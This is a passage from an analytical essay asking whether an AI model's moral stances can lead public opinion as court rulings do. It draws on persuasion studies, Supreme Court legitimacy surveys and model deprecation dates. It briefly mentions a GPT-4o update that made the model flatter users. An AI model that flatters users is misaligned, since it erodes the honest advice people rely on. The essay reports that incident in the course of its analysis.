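A change in an AI model is harder to explain. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, an article from late 2025, reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous moral dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, and it raises several possible explanations. Better logic might make it easier for a model to add up lives than to respect rights, which are harder to turn into a calculation. In that case the change would be an accident. The developers might have introduced their own ethical judgments, which could make the change a correction. Or the model might have adopted its users' moral leanings and returned them as advice, which is closer to yielding. The model's answers would look much the same in each case.

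A developer can help users judge a change in a model's answers by explaining what happened. Outsiders could classify the update that made GPT-4o flatter users as an accident because OpenAI explained it, though they had to take the company's word for much of it. Without such an explanation, a user who sees a new answer about factory farming has little idea whether the model has become more or less reliable.

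### New versions that return to the same stance

Retraining can also produce evidence for a position that precedent cannot. A judge who upholds a ruling out of deference adds little to the case for it, because she would have upheld it anyway. A new version of a model isn't bound by the previous version's stance, so if developers train it afresh and it takes the same stance, that is some evidence that there are good reasons for it.

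Suppose a fresh version returns to well-grounded stances 80% of the time and to others 50% of the time. A return is then 1.6 times as likely if the stance is well grounded. One return raises the probability that the stance is well grounded from 50% to about 62%. Four independent returns multiply the odds by 1.6 four times, to about 6.6 to 1, or a probability of about 87%. That is higher than the 80% probability that came from surviving ten years of challenge.

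The probability depends heavily on how independent the four returns are. If the later versions were bound to repeat the first, the four returns count as one and the probability stays at about 62%. If they contain as much information as two independent returns, it is about 72%.

The stances of successive models from one company are probably closer to correlated than independent, since the company may reuse the sample answers that Bhatia and colleagues found can set a stance. Agreement between rival companies' models is better evidence, but those models also learn from overlapping text.

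The figure of 1.6 is also open to challenge. A stance may return because the arguments for it are good or because it is common in the training text. If stances return only because they are common, an ungrounded stance would return just as often, and even a hundred returns would leave the probability at 50%. This worry is smaller for a moral lead, because a view that most of the text opposes is less likely to return merely by being common, though the developer's later training could still explain its return.

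Some users already treat agreement among a model's answers as evidence. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) describes people who saw several of a model's answers to one question at once. One participant liked having ten outputs because they gave "a little bit more confirmation". Another said that frequent disagreement among the ten would reduce their trust. Disagreement is a good reason for doubt, since conflicting answers can't all be right, but agreement is a weaker reason for confidence because all ten answers come from the same weights and may share the same mistake.

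### How Americans react when the Supreme Court changes course

If a court loses credibility by changing position, people should at least care whether courts follow precedent, and in general they do. In *The American public's attitudes over how judges use legal principles*, Rivero and Stone (2023) found strong support for following precedent among both liberals and conservatives in a 2017 survey of more than 2,300 Americans. They also found in an experiment that people supported a decision more when its reasoning matched the legal principles they favoured.

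Saks and Borgida asked how much this general regard matters in real cases. They first gave people online a definition of precedent and measured how much participants valued it. In a second survey, some participants read statements by Supreme Court justices that gave precedent either full or qualified support. Everyone then read about two decisions that had overturned precedents, *Dobbs* and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). *Loper Bright* ended a doctrine that let federal agencies fill in the details of unclear laws as long as their interpretation was reasonable. Participants said whether they would have kept each precedent. The final sample had 270 people.

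Liberals and conservatives valued precedent almost equally, with average scores of 3.93 and 3.98. On *Dobbs*, participants' views on abortion predicted their choice, but how much they valued precedent did not. After adjusting for other factors, Saks and Borgida found that the odds of keeping *Roe* were about 85% lower for pro-life participants than for pro-choice participants. On *Loper*, valuing precedent did predict the choice, though the result only just reached statistical significance. Each extra point on the scale roughly doubled the odds of keeping the old doctrine.

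Participants' self-described ideology predicted neither choice, possibly because it overlapped too closely with the study's other measures for the analysis to isolate its effect. But conservatives were more likely than liberals to call the winning side's argument very or extremely strong (57% versus 12% in *Dobbs*, and 39% versus 27% in *Loper*). Reading the justices' statements about precedent made no clear difference to what people chose.

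About half the participants were at least moderately familiar with *Dobbs*, but only 18% with *Loper*. People may use precedent as a guide when they have no strong view of their own. Attempts to lead moral opinion usually concern questions on which many people do have strong views. If so, consistency may add less to a court's influence on abortion than on the powers of federal agencies, even if people have equal reason to value it on both.

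The best evidence that a reversal can damage a court comes from political scientist James Gibson's surveys of the Supreme Court's legitimacy. *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* (Gibson, 2025) compares separate national samples from before and after *Dobbs*. In three surveys between July 2020 and March 2021, between 25.5% and 31.5% of respondents gave no supportive answer to any of three questions about the Court's legitimacy. The figure was 45.0% in July 2022, just after the decision, and 40.7% in February 2023. On Gibson's fuller measure of support, the fall since 2020 was statistically significant, but the change between the last two surveys was not. Because he did not follow the same people over time, the surveys can't identify which people changed their minds.

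Gibson (2024), in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy*, reports a survey from October 2023 in which support for the Court appeared to reach a new low. He distinguishes satisfaction with the Court's performance from loyalty to it as an institution. In an experiment, he asked people to imagine a new ruling that either legalised or outlawed nearly all abortions nationwide. Their satisfaction depended on whether they liked the ruling, but their loyalty hardly changed during the interview. Gibson thinks loyalty falls more slowly, as disappointments build up. A court that changes position can therefore rely on loyalty built over generations, whereas AI companies have had only a few years to earn any.

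The surveys cannot show how much of the damage after *Dobbs* came from the change of position, because the Court both overturned a precedent and removed a right that many people wanted to keep. Another of Gibson's results suggests that the outcome mattered more. *Post-Dobbs, Supreme Court's legitimacy at risk*, an article from his university, WashU, reports that 64% of people who opposed *Dobbs* would support doing away with the Court if it went on to outlaw abortion in all circumstances. Among people who supported *Dobbs*, 28% would support doing away with the Court if it reversed the decision and restored abortion rights.

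Restoring abortion rights would be the clearer reversal, so it should have provoked the stronger reaction if people punished inconsistency for its own sake. The comparison is rough, because the two groups probably differed in how much they liked the Court to begin with. Still, it makes Fearon's argument harder to apply to courts. Audience costs make a commitment credible only if the audience punishes the retreat itself, and many Americans seem to punish the Court for results they dislike.

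### How users respond to inconsistent moral advice

Inconsistent moral advice from AI models can sway users, at least when they do not know that the advice is inconsistent. For *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it.

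The researchers then gave each participant in an online experiment one of six such answers. Some participants had to judge whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a track where it would kill one person instead of five, and others whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop it. A label attributed the answer to either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor. Of 1,851 recruits, the researchers analysed the 767 who could later identify both the advice and its source.

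The advice changed people's judgments in both dilemmas, and knowing that it came from a chatbot made little difference. In the bridge dilemma, 63% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT's advice was in favor of it, but only 25% when the advice was against it. Yet 80% of participants claimed they would have made the same judgment without advice.

In a follow-up study, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were persuading people. In May 2023 they repeated the bridge dilemma and removed the arguments from half the answers. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70% of those advised to push the stranger approved of pushing him, compared with 27% of those advised against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, and the differences between advice with and without reasons were not statistically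 significant. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome advice because it offers a way out.

These experiments show that a model can have far more influence than credibility. They can't show whether inconsistency makes a model less credible, because each participant saw only one answer and didn't know that ChatGPT had given others the opposite one. As evidence about ChatGPT, they are now mostly of historical interest, since by the time of the follow-up its answers no longer favored either side of the trolley problem.

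Later studies also found that AI can influence people's decisions independently of how much they trust it. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much effect as an expert's, although some decisions were harder to influence, particularly those based on negative emotions. People who were more afraid of being wrong were easier to influence, but this was unrelated to how much they trusted AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment of the switch dilemma after reading a model's counterargument, and 37% reversed their judgment of the bridge dilemma. That study had no comparison group with human counterarguments, so the arguments may have mattered more than their source.

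People can also trust an adviser without being influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones. But they made similar donation decisions whether they had talked to an AI model, a person or nobody.

Some studies did let people see a model contradict itself, though on questions of fact. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult questions and answers from a fictional AI model. Participants relied less on its wrong answers when its explanations contained contradictions. In a similar test reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), inconsistent explanations lowered people's average confidence in their own answers from 5.24 to 4.68 and their ratings of the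 model's justification from 5.42 to 4.20.

People seem to trust a source less when they notice an inconsistency. But the contradictions they noticed were within a single explanation on the screen. A user whose model condemned factory farming in March and declined to judge it in September would have to remember the first answer to notice a conflict.

People can also learn from a model's track record if somebody tells them when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an assigned answer to each. When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, they trusted consistently accurate assistants 67% of the time and consistently inaccurate ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded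 them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the accurate one. Participants tended to rely heavily on the assistants from the start, and relied on them less only after seeing evidence of mistakes.

Contested moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, so users rarely get this kind of feedback about a model's moral stances. A visible change of stance may be one of the few signs that an earlier answer was doubtful, and users miss that sign if the change is silent.

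### Whether retreat is free for a developer

The assumption behind the argument about costly signals, that a developer loses nothing when it drops a stance, is an exaggeration. The protest over GPT-4o showed that users can make it difficult for a developer to replace a model, and businesses that build on a model have to test its successor. A developer might also be embarrassed if its new model openly contradicted its published specification.

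Consequences like user protests and retesting expenses do little to make a particular moral stance credible. The GPT-4o protest was not mainly about the model's moral views, so it gave OpenAI no special reason to preserve them. Retesting costs businesses about the same whether the new version's stances are better or worse, so it discourages corrections as much as careless changes. People also can't punish a developer for dropping a stance if they don't notice, so a developer that expects to drop one quietly has little reason to avoid taking it.

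A developer can also lose money by keeping a stance. Suppose a model's condemnation of factory farming costs its developer $3 million a year in lost contracts with food companies, and the developer keeps the stance through four years of new versions. Giving up $12 million would be good evidence of commitment, but only if outsiders knew about the losses and knew that the developer could have changed the model's stance. Otherwise they might suspect that the developer had never noticed it.

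A court also loses less by changing position than the comparison with a builder's guarantee suggests. Supreme Court justices serve for life, so voters cannot remove them for overruling a precedent. Gibson measured damage to the Court as an institution, and the prospect of that damage did not stop the majority in *Dobbs*. A court that overrules itself still faces public criticism that a developer can avoid by saying nothing. The difference is much smaller for a developer that announces and explains its changes.

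## How the public adjusts to a ruling or to an AI model's stance

People can adjust to a ruling without finding it credible. After *Dobbs* allowed states to ban abortion, clinics in states with bans had to stop offering it, whatever their staff thought of the justices' reasoning. A ruling can also change people's own beliefs or their sense of what others believe, and either can change without the other.

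Suppose a court legalises same-sex marriage. A father who opposes it may or may not change his *private attitude*. He may also conclude that most of his neighbours now accept such marriages, which changes his *perceived norm*, his belief about what other people think and do. His employer extends its pension scheme to same-sex spouses, and his daughter sets a date for her wedding to another woman. These changes in *plans and institutions* can happen even if he remains opposed.

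The pension scheme depends most on the ruling lasting, because the employer is making commitments for decades. A perceived norm could change on the day of the ruling, since the news alone may suggest where public opinion is heading. An overruling a year later would suggest the opposite. The father's private attitude may or may not depend on how long the ruling lasts. If the court's arguments persuade him, he still has those arguments after an overruling. If he would come round only after living next door to a married couple for ten years, the ruling has to last that long.

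### Same-sex marriage and *Dobbs*

In June 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Obergefell v. Hodges* that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage* (2017), Tankard and Paluck surveyed the same 1,063 people five times, from March until about four weeks after the ruling. Participants' own attitudes did not change. Their estimates of how many Americans supported same-sex marriage jumped just after the ruling and were still higher weeks later. According to Princeton University's *Supreme Court Rulings Can Signal a Shift in Societal Norms* (2017), people also became more confident, whatever their politics, that support would keep growing.

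Before the ruling, Tankard and Paluck had run an experiment with 1,673 other people. Some read that experts thought the Court would probably rule in favour of same-sex marriage, and others read that it probably would not. The first group gave higher estimates of public support and had more favourable attitudes themselves. The real ruling did not change people's own attitudes. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms*, Tankard suggests that people's opinions are hard to shift because they are tied to other views, such as religious ones. An effect measured minutes after reading a forecast also may not last over months of ordinary life.

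Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?* describes two obvious explanations for the jump in perceived support. People may have trusted the Court to know which way the country was moving, or they may have noticed the celebrations, such as the wedding photographs that filled social media and the rainbow lights on the White House. *Obergefell* can't be used to separate the two explanations, because the ruling and the celebrations both suggested that support was growing.

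*Dobbs* could show how the public adjusts to a ruling, because it went against majority opinion. For *Effects of a US Supreme Court ruling to restrict abortion rights* (2023), Clark, Paluck and colleagues happened to survey Americans in April 2022, shortly before the draft opinion leaked. They surveyed many of the same people again after the leak in May, and again starting three days after the final ruling in June. At both later dates they also surveyed a new national sample of about 5,000 people, in case answering the same questions repeatedly had influenced the original group.

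Perceived support for legal abortion rose after the ruling that restricted it, by 2.4 percentage points among people surveyed repeatedly and 2.0 points in fresh samples. Americans' actual support had grown by about 6 points in the previous decade. Personal attitudes hardly changed after the ruling. *How the Supreme Court's Abortion Ruling Played* (Gilson, 2023) reports that around 60% of respondents supported legal abortion both before and after the decision. Personal support rose by 2.6 points in the fresh samples but did not change significantly among people surveyed repeatedly, and moral opposition to abortion stayed the same in both groups.

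Clark and colleagues think that people took their cue from the public reaction. Of the 21 polls on abortion they found from the period, 20 showed strong support for abortion rights, and the news media covered only those 20. Immediately after the ruling, some 4 million tweets engaged with polls showing that most Americans disagreed with the Court. This explanation fits the direction of the change, but the evidence for it is indirect. People who had learned of the leak from social media did perceive more support for abortion, but they were also more supportive themselves, so they may already have differed from other respondents. The researchers also didn't ask about norms and personal attitudes until after the leak, so their figures, which compare May with June, would miss anything that changed in the first days after it.

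The Court did move some beliefs toward its own position. After the leak, the share of people who thought *Roe* should be overturned rose by 3.0 points in the repeated group and 6.4 in the fresh samples, mostly because Republicans changed their answers. The Mississippi law banned most abortions after 15 weeks, and the average estimate of when a fetus is viable fell from just above 15 weeks to just below. People seem willing to let the Court influence their views of what the Constitution requires, and even their estimates of viability, without changing their minds about abortion.

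The two rulings suggest that a court's stance affects perceived norms most when people have little other evidence. In the 2015 experiment, participants had only the forecast of a ruling, and it raised their estimates of public support. In 2022, people had polls, protests and a great deal of commentary, which outweighed the Court's contrary ruling.

### Does adjustment work through reliance?

A ruling doesn't have to be durable to start changing what people regard as normal, although a quick reversal might undo the change. In the surveys, perceived norms changed within days, before anyone could know how long either ruling would last. In the 2015 experiment, they changed in response to a forecast, when there was no ruling to rely on. The argument about moral leads assumes a different order, in which a durable ruling first lets people make plans and their sense of what is normal changes later.

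Abortion also shows that a long-lasting ruling doesn't necessarily change private attitudes. *Roe* stood for 49 years. In *Moving a Mountain*, the sociologist Michael Rosenfeld describes American attitudes to abortion rights as stable over time, which is the usual pattern, whereas support for same-sex marriage rose from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016. Most of that rise came before *Obergefell*, but support kept growing afterwards. *Minority stress, distress, and suicide attempts in three cohorts*, which draws on a different series of polls, puts it at 60% in 2015 and 67% in 2018.

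The justices in *Casey* believed that people had built their lives around *Roe*. The surveys by Tankard and Paluck and by Clark and colleagues did not ask about plans, so they leave this part of the premise untested. A woman could plan her career on the assumption that abortion was available and still think it wrong. Millions of people can therefore rely on a ruling for decades without any change in the moral disagreement.

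A lasting ruling might still change attitudes slowly, through the plans people base on it. When same-sex couples marry, for example, their neighbours may get used to them and opinions may soften. A study of anti-gay bias across the United States is compatible with this. Massachusetts legalised same-sex marriage in 2004, and most other states followed before the national ruling. According to the McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S*, bias fell more sharply in states that passed their own laws. In the 15 states that had not, Inverse reports that bias had been falling but rose after *Obergefell*. Eric Hehman, one of the researchers, suspects that people there felt the decision threatened their values, though his data can't test this and he thinks the increase has probably faded since.

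*Perceived psychosocial impacts of legalized same-sex marriage*, a review of earlier research, lists four responses that scholars have predicted: attitudes follow the law, they turn against it, they polarise, or the law makes no difference because it only reflects a change that has already happened. In the state comparison, attitudes roughly followed the law in some states and turned against it in others. The comparison cannot show how much the durability of the laws mattered, because states that legalised same-sex marriage early also differed from the rest in many other ways.

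### How long an AI conversation changes someone's mind

Most people learn about a ruling from the news, but a chatbot can argue with each person individually and can shift their private attitudes much further than a ruling does, at least for a while.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had British adults discuss policy questions with an AI model or a human persuader. Some of the human persuaders were champion debaters. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 of them re-rated the same policies. In this group, the AI models had originally moved opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that chatted about something non-political. A median of ten months later, 1.9 points remained, or about 14% of the effect.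 The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Earlier studies measured persuasion over shorter periods. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election in which a short exchange moved support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that shift remained a month later. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the model would try to persuade them, so voters might react differently in a real campaign.

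Feelings towards other people may fade faster than opinions about policy. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes with a bot that either explained how Republicans think about the environment or discussed cats and dogs. The political chat made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had gone within a week. By contrast, in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people who became more intellectually humble after talking with an AI model had kept the whole gain after 14 days. But humility is a general habit of mind, and someone can become humbler without changing any particular opinion.

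Two small experiments measured moral judgments directly. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built one chatbot that defended moral rules and another that defended whatever produced the best overall result, and 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one or the other. Right afterwards, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured results. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, although Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit this.

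In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 students and other young adults to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. Among the 47 who returned about two weeks later, ratings of the acts they had initially judged harshly fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the acts they had initially judged mildly rose after the conversation and stayed higher.

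In Teng and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people rate the same thing again. The comparison scenes, which participants discussed without any moral argument, started much nearer the middle and so had less room to drift. Teng and colleagues report further checks that ruled out drift as the explanation for their results, but an experiment in which the chatbot sometimes pushed people towards the extremes would be a better test.

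In all these studies, changes in people's opinions faded or lasted without any retraining of the model, because participants had a conversation with it and the researchers arranged no further contact. Suppose a conversation about factory farming moves a woman's view by 10 points. At the rates found for policy opinions, about 4 points would remain after a month and 1.5 after ten months. If the provider replaced the model after six months with one that took the opposite stance, most of the original change would already have disappeared. If she consulted the model every week, more of the change would remain when it was replaced, because each conversation would have renewed the effect. None of these experiments tested that situation.

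The effect on people's actions may fade too. Immediately after a conversation with Hackenburg and colleagues' model, participants gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than a control group did. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered them another chance to donate and detected no effect. A donation is closer to a plan than a survey answer is, but it is still a single choice that doesn't commit the donor to anything afterwards.

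The evidence on courts barely overlaps with the evidence on AI models. After a ruling, people's perceptions of norms changed, but their private attitudes mostly did not. Private attitudes did change after conversations with a model, but none of these researchers reported asking participants whether they now thought other people agreed. The larger opinion shifts that models produce in an afternoon therefore don't show that they change society more than courts do. Hackenburg and colleagues' models also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and few citizens ever hear that much of the argument for a ruling.

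### What frequent change might do

Models replaced every few months could affect adjustment in at least three ways, and there are reasons to believe each of them.

- *Unsettling*: frequent change stops people from settling on anything.
- *Small steps*: people absorb many small changes more easily than one large ruling.
- *Indifference*: people take no notice of a model's stance as such, so there is nothing to adjust to.

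The argument that frequent retraining unsettles people is strongest when they make plans based on a model's stance. Suppose a care home uses a model to advise staff on when to override residents' wishes for their own safety. Rewriting the home's guidance to match the model's stance would take 120 hours and then save 20 hours a month, so the home would recover that time after six months. If a new version changed the stance every four months, the rewrite would save only 80 hours before it was out of date, and the manager would have no good reason to start it.

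But versions differ less than that. If each release has a one-in-three chance of changing this stance, the stance will last for three releases on average, or a year. The guidance would then save 240 hours for 120 hours of work. Frequent changes to the stance discourage planning, but the stance can change much less often than the model does. The manager has no way of knowing the odds, so she may not rewrite the guidance even when the stance would have lasted.

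The best evidence for small steps is that bias fell in states after they legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in the 15 states where a federal ruling legalised it. However, that ruling was both sudden and imposed from outside, and residents of those states might have resented a gradual change just as much if the federal government had imposed it. Users of an AI model likewise don't get a vote on its retraining.

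Small changes also have to go in a consistent direction for the public to adjust to them. People could perhaps get used to the steady movement away from public opinion that Kirgis found, but they would have nothing in particular to get used to if a model kept reversing itself.

Even when the steps add up to a change, people may accept them only because they don't notice it. Their lack of complaint is then poor evidence that they have adjusted as the employer did when it changed its pension scheme.

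An AI model's stance most plausibly has no effect on people's perceptions of social norms. People learn of a major ruling at about the same time and know that others have too, whereas a chatbot answers one person in private. When Timoneda tested OpenAI's system, it gave liberals and conservatives different answers about abortion, so a user who took its answer as a sign of public opinion would mostly be learning about her own politics.

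People can be influenced by a model's stance without taking notice of it. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study found the chatbot that had argued with them no more convincing than the neutral one, even though their ratings had moved. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not reduce its persuasive effect. If people respond to the arguments in front of them and pay little attention to the source, they would be adjusting to each conversation rather than to the model, and they can't be relying on the model to keep its position.

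People do notice a change of position that happens in front of them. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants discussed eating habits with two AI agents, one of which tried to persuade the other. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent accepted the argument midway than when it held out. A model that openly announced a new stance might therefore win some users over by changing, a possibility none of the three predictions covers. But participants could see the argument the agent was responding to, while users seldom see why a new version of a model differs from the old one.

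The three predictions are largely compatible because each fits a different kind of adjustment. Frequent change could simultaneously discourage the care home from planning, shift private attitudes in small steps and leave perceived norms unchanged. The prediction about norms seems the safest for now, but it might become less safe. Newspapers reported it when Grok's answer about the number of genders changed in July 2025, and wide coverage of models' stances could give people the kind of public signal they get from a ruling.

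### An experiment to separate the predictions

Researchers could test the predictions by giving several thousand people the same AI assistant for six months and varying only its stance on factory farming. The assistant would keep its stance throughout for one group, become a little more critical each month for a second, make the whole change at once in month three for a third, and switch back and forth for a fourth. Half of each group would get a notice whenever the stance changed.

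Every month, participants would give their own view and estimate how many of their compatriots shared it. To measure planning, the researchers could offer a choice between a cheap vegetarian meal subscription that runs for a year and a dearer one that people can cancel at any time. The results to look for would be these:

- *Unsettling* predicts that people whose assistant keeps switching will choose the year-long subscription least often, especially if they receive the notices.
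- *Small steps* predicts that people whose assistant changes gradually will end up closer to its final stance, and object less, than those who get the whole change at once. To count as adjustment and not mere inattention, this should hold among people who receive the notices too.
- *Indifference* predicts that estimates of public opinion and choices of subscription will be much the same in every group, with or without notices. Participants' own views might still follow whatever the assistant argued most recently.

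A survey before and after a real release, similar to Clark and colleagues' work, would be cheaper and closer to ordinary life but harder to interpret. News of the *Dobbs* leak reached the whole country in a day, whereas people start using a new model at different times, choose which company's model to use, and often don't know that the version has changed. Researchers would need participants' permission to see which version answered them on which date, and would have to begin before the provider announced the release.

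## How long a moral lead lasts

Some adjustments to a moral stance, such as setting up a pension scheme for same-sex spouses, depend on the stance lasting for years. US Supreme Court rulings usually last that long. Few versions of an AI model stay in use for that long, although their successors may keep the same stance.

### How often the Supreme Court overrules itself

David Schultz, in BG Independent News' *The Supreme Court has overturned precedent dozens of times*, counts 145 constitutional precedents that the Court reversed between 1789 and 2020, about 0.6% of the 25,544 opinions and judgments it issued after oral argument in that period. According to the National Constitution Center, the Library of Congress estimates that the Court had overruled itself in 232 cases by 2020, including decisions about statutes. That would be about 0.9% of the opinions and judgments Schultz counts.

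Counts differ partly because the Court doesn't always announce that it is overruling a decision. The government's list, GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), warns that readers sometimes have to deduce an overruling from related cases. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* (April 2026) instead measures the share of decisions that overrule an earlier one, which it puts at about 1% for the previous 20 terms. The Court was then considering whether to overrule two more precedents, and it has since overruled both.

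These small shares understate the risk to a moral lead, because nobody ever asks the Court to overrule most of its decisions. Opponents of a ruling on a contested moral question keep bringing new cases.

Of the precedents the Supreme Court has overruled, the longest-standing was an 1855 rule of maritime law, which lasted 136 years, and the shortest was a rule about police searches of packages in cars, which lasted 11 months. Quartz's *Fewer than 2% of Supreme Court rulings are ever overturned* reports that three-quarters of overturned decisions were less than 40 years old, and concludes that decisions become less likely to be overturned as they age. That may be true, but the figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because few precedents have existed long enough to be overturned at an old age.

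The US Supreme Court has overturned some of its rulings on moral questions much sooner than others. In 1940 it let schools expel Jehovah's Witness children who refused to salute the flag, but reversed itself three years later. Its 1986 decision that states could make gay sex a crime lasted 17 years, and *Roe v. Wade* lasted 49. Only *Roe* could count as a moral lead, since the other two decisions upheld existing restrictions.

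### Precedents that fade

A precedent can lose influence even if no court overrules it. In 1976 William Landes and Richard Posner proposed treating precedents as a kind of capital, like a factory's machines. According to a review on Jotwell, they thought the information precedents provide loses value as society changes, and they measured this decline by counting how often judges cite a decision.

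Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, applied this measure to decisions of different ages. The Supreme Court's citations of a decision fell by about 81% between the decision's first and twentieth years, and citations by the federal courts of appeals fell by about 85%. At a steady rate, the Supreme Court's decline would be about 8% a year. Few of the characteristics they examined, including ideological ones, much affected how fast citations declined.

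A ruling can be cited less without losing influence. Judges may stop citing it because they have lost interest in it, but also because everybody obeys it and nobody brings a case. They may also cite a newer decision that restates the same rule, so the rule lasts even as the original case is cited less, much as a model's stance can survive in its successors. But a ruling that remains valid law for decades may have most of its influence early on, so the date of its overruling can overstate how long it led others.

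### The lifetimes of model versions

Developers publish the dates when they withdraw models from their programming interfaces. The withdrawal dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations*, with later additions by OpenAI. The starting dates for OpenAI's models come from endoflife.date, a community-run tracker. The starting dates for Anthropic's models are the snapshot dates in their names, which can be a few days earlier than the public release.

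| Version | Released or dated | Withdrawn | Approximate life |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 3 years 7 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | 2 years 8 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (scheduled) | 1 year 4 months |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 1 year 10 months |
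| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 February 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 1 year |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 1 year |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 (scheduled) | 1 year 2 months |

Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* notes that the company has deprecated most models about a year after release. Deprecation is the announcement that a model will be withdrawn, which Anthropic makes at least 60 days in advance. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and at least three months' for specialised ones such as GPT-5.3 Chat, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act faster.

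Some of the lifetimes in the table are longer than that of any single fixed version of the model. OpenAI withdrew the original March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 seven months before it withdrew the last snapshot. Software developers will have access to GPT-4o until 2027, but most ChatGPT users lost it in February 2026.

A model version also spends much of its life in use after a newer one is available. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 75 days later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends the new model for its better documents, cleaner code and lower prices. A business might well switch for those reasons and also get a model with a different stance on factory farming.

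### Surviving five years

Suppose each new version of a model has a 90% chance of keeping its predecessor's stance on factory farming, and the developer releases three versions a year. The chance that the stance survives two releases is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Over five years it has to survive 15 releases, and 0.9 to the power of 15 is about 21%.

A court ruling with a 1% chance of being overruled each year has about a 95% chance of surviving five years (0.99^5). For a model's stance to match that, each new version would need about a 99.7% chance of keeping it. At 97%, the stance would have only a 63% chance of lasting five years. At the original rates, half of such stances would have been dropped by the seventh release, after a little more than two years, while half of such rulings would still stand after 68 years.

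These rates are invented, and a yearly risk of 1% is far too high for an average Supreme Court decision. Quartz counts 161 decisions that the Court overturned between 1946 and 2020, or about two a year. If the Court could have overruled any of 9,000 earlier decisions in a typical year, the average decision's risk was about 0.02%. A controversial moral ruling has a much higher risk, which changes with the Court's membership. *Roe* survived a direct challenge in 1992, but the Court overturned it in 2022, after three new justices had joined since 2017. The Congressional Research Service concluded from its survey of past cases that it is hard to predict when the Court will overrule a decision, so any fixed yearly rate deserves little confidence.

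Three releases a year may be too low an estimate for some developers. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had released models from seven numbered generations that year, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. At seven releases a year, a stance with a 90% chance of surviving each release would have a 2.5% chance of lasting five years. But developers who release more often probably change less each time, so a stance should be more likely to survive each release.

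The calculation also assumes that a stance, once lost, never returns, although it can. If a version that lacks the stance has a 30% chance of being followed by one that has it, then after 15 releases there is about a 75% chance that the current version condemns factory farming. The chance that every version did so is still only 21%, and on average the stance would have disappeared slightly more than once. Those odds might satisfy a campaigner who wants the model to condemn factory farming in five years, but not the teacher with 60 hours of worksheets, because one interruption in September is enough to spoil her course.

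### What carries a lead forward

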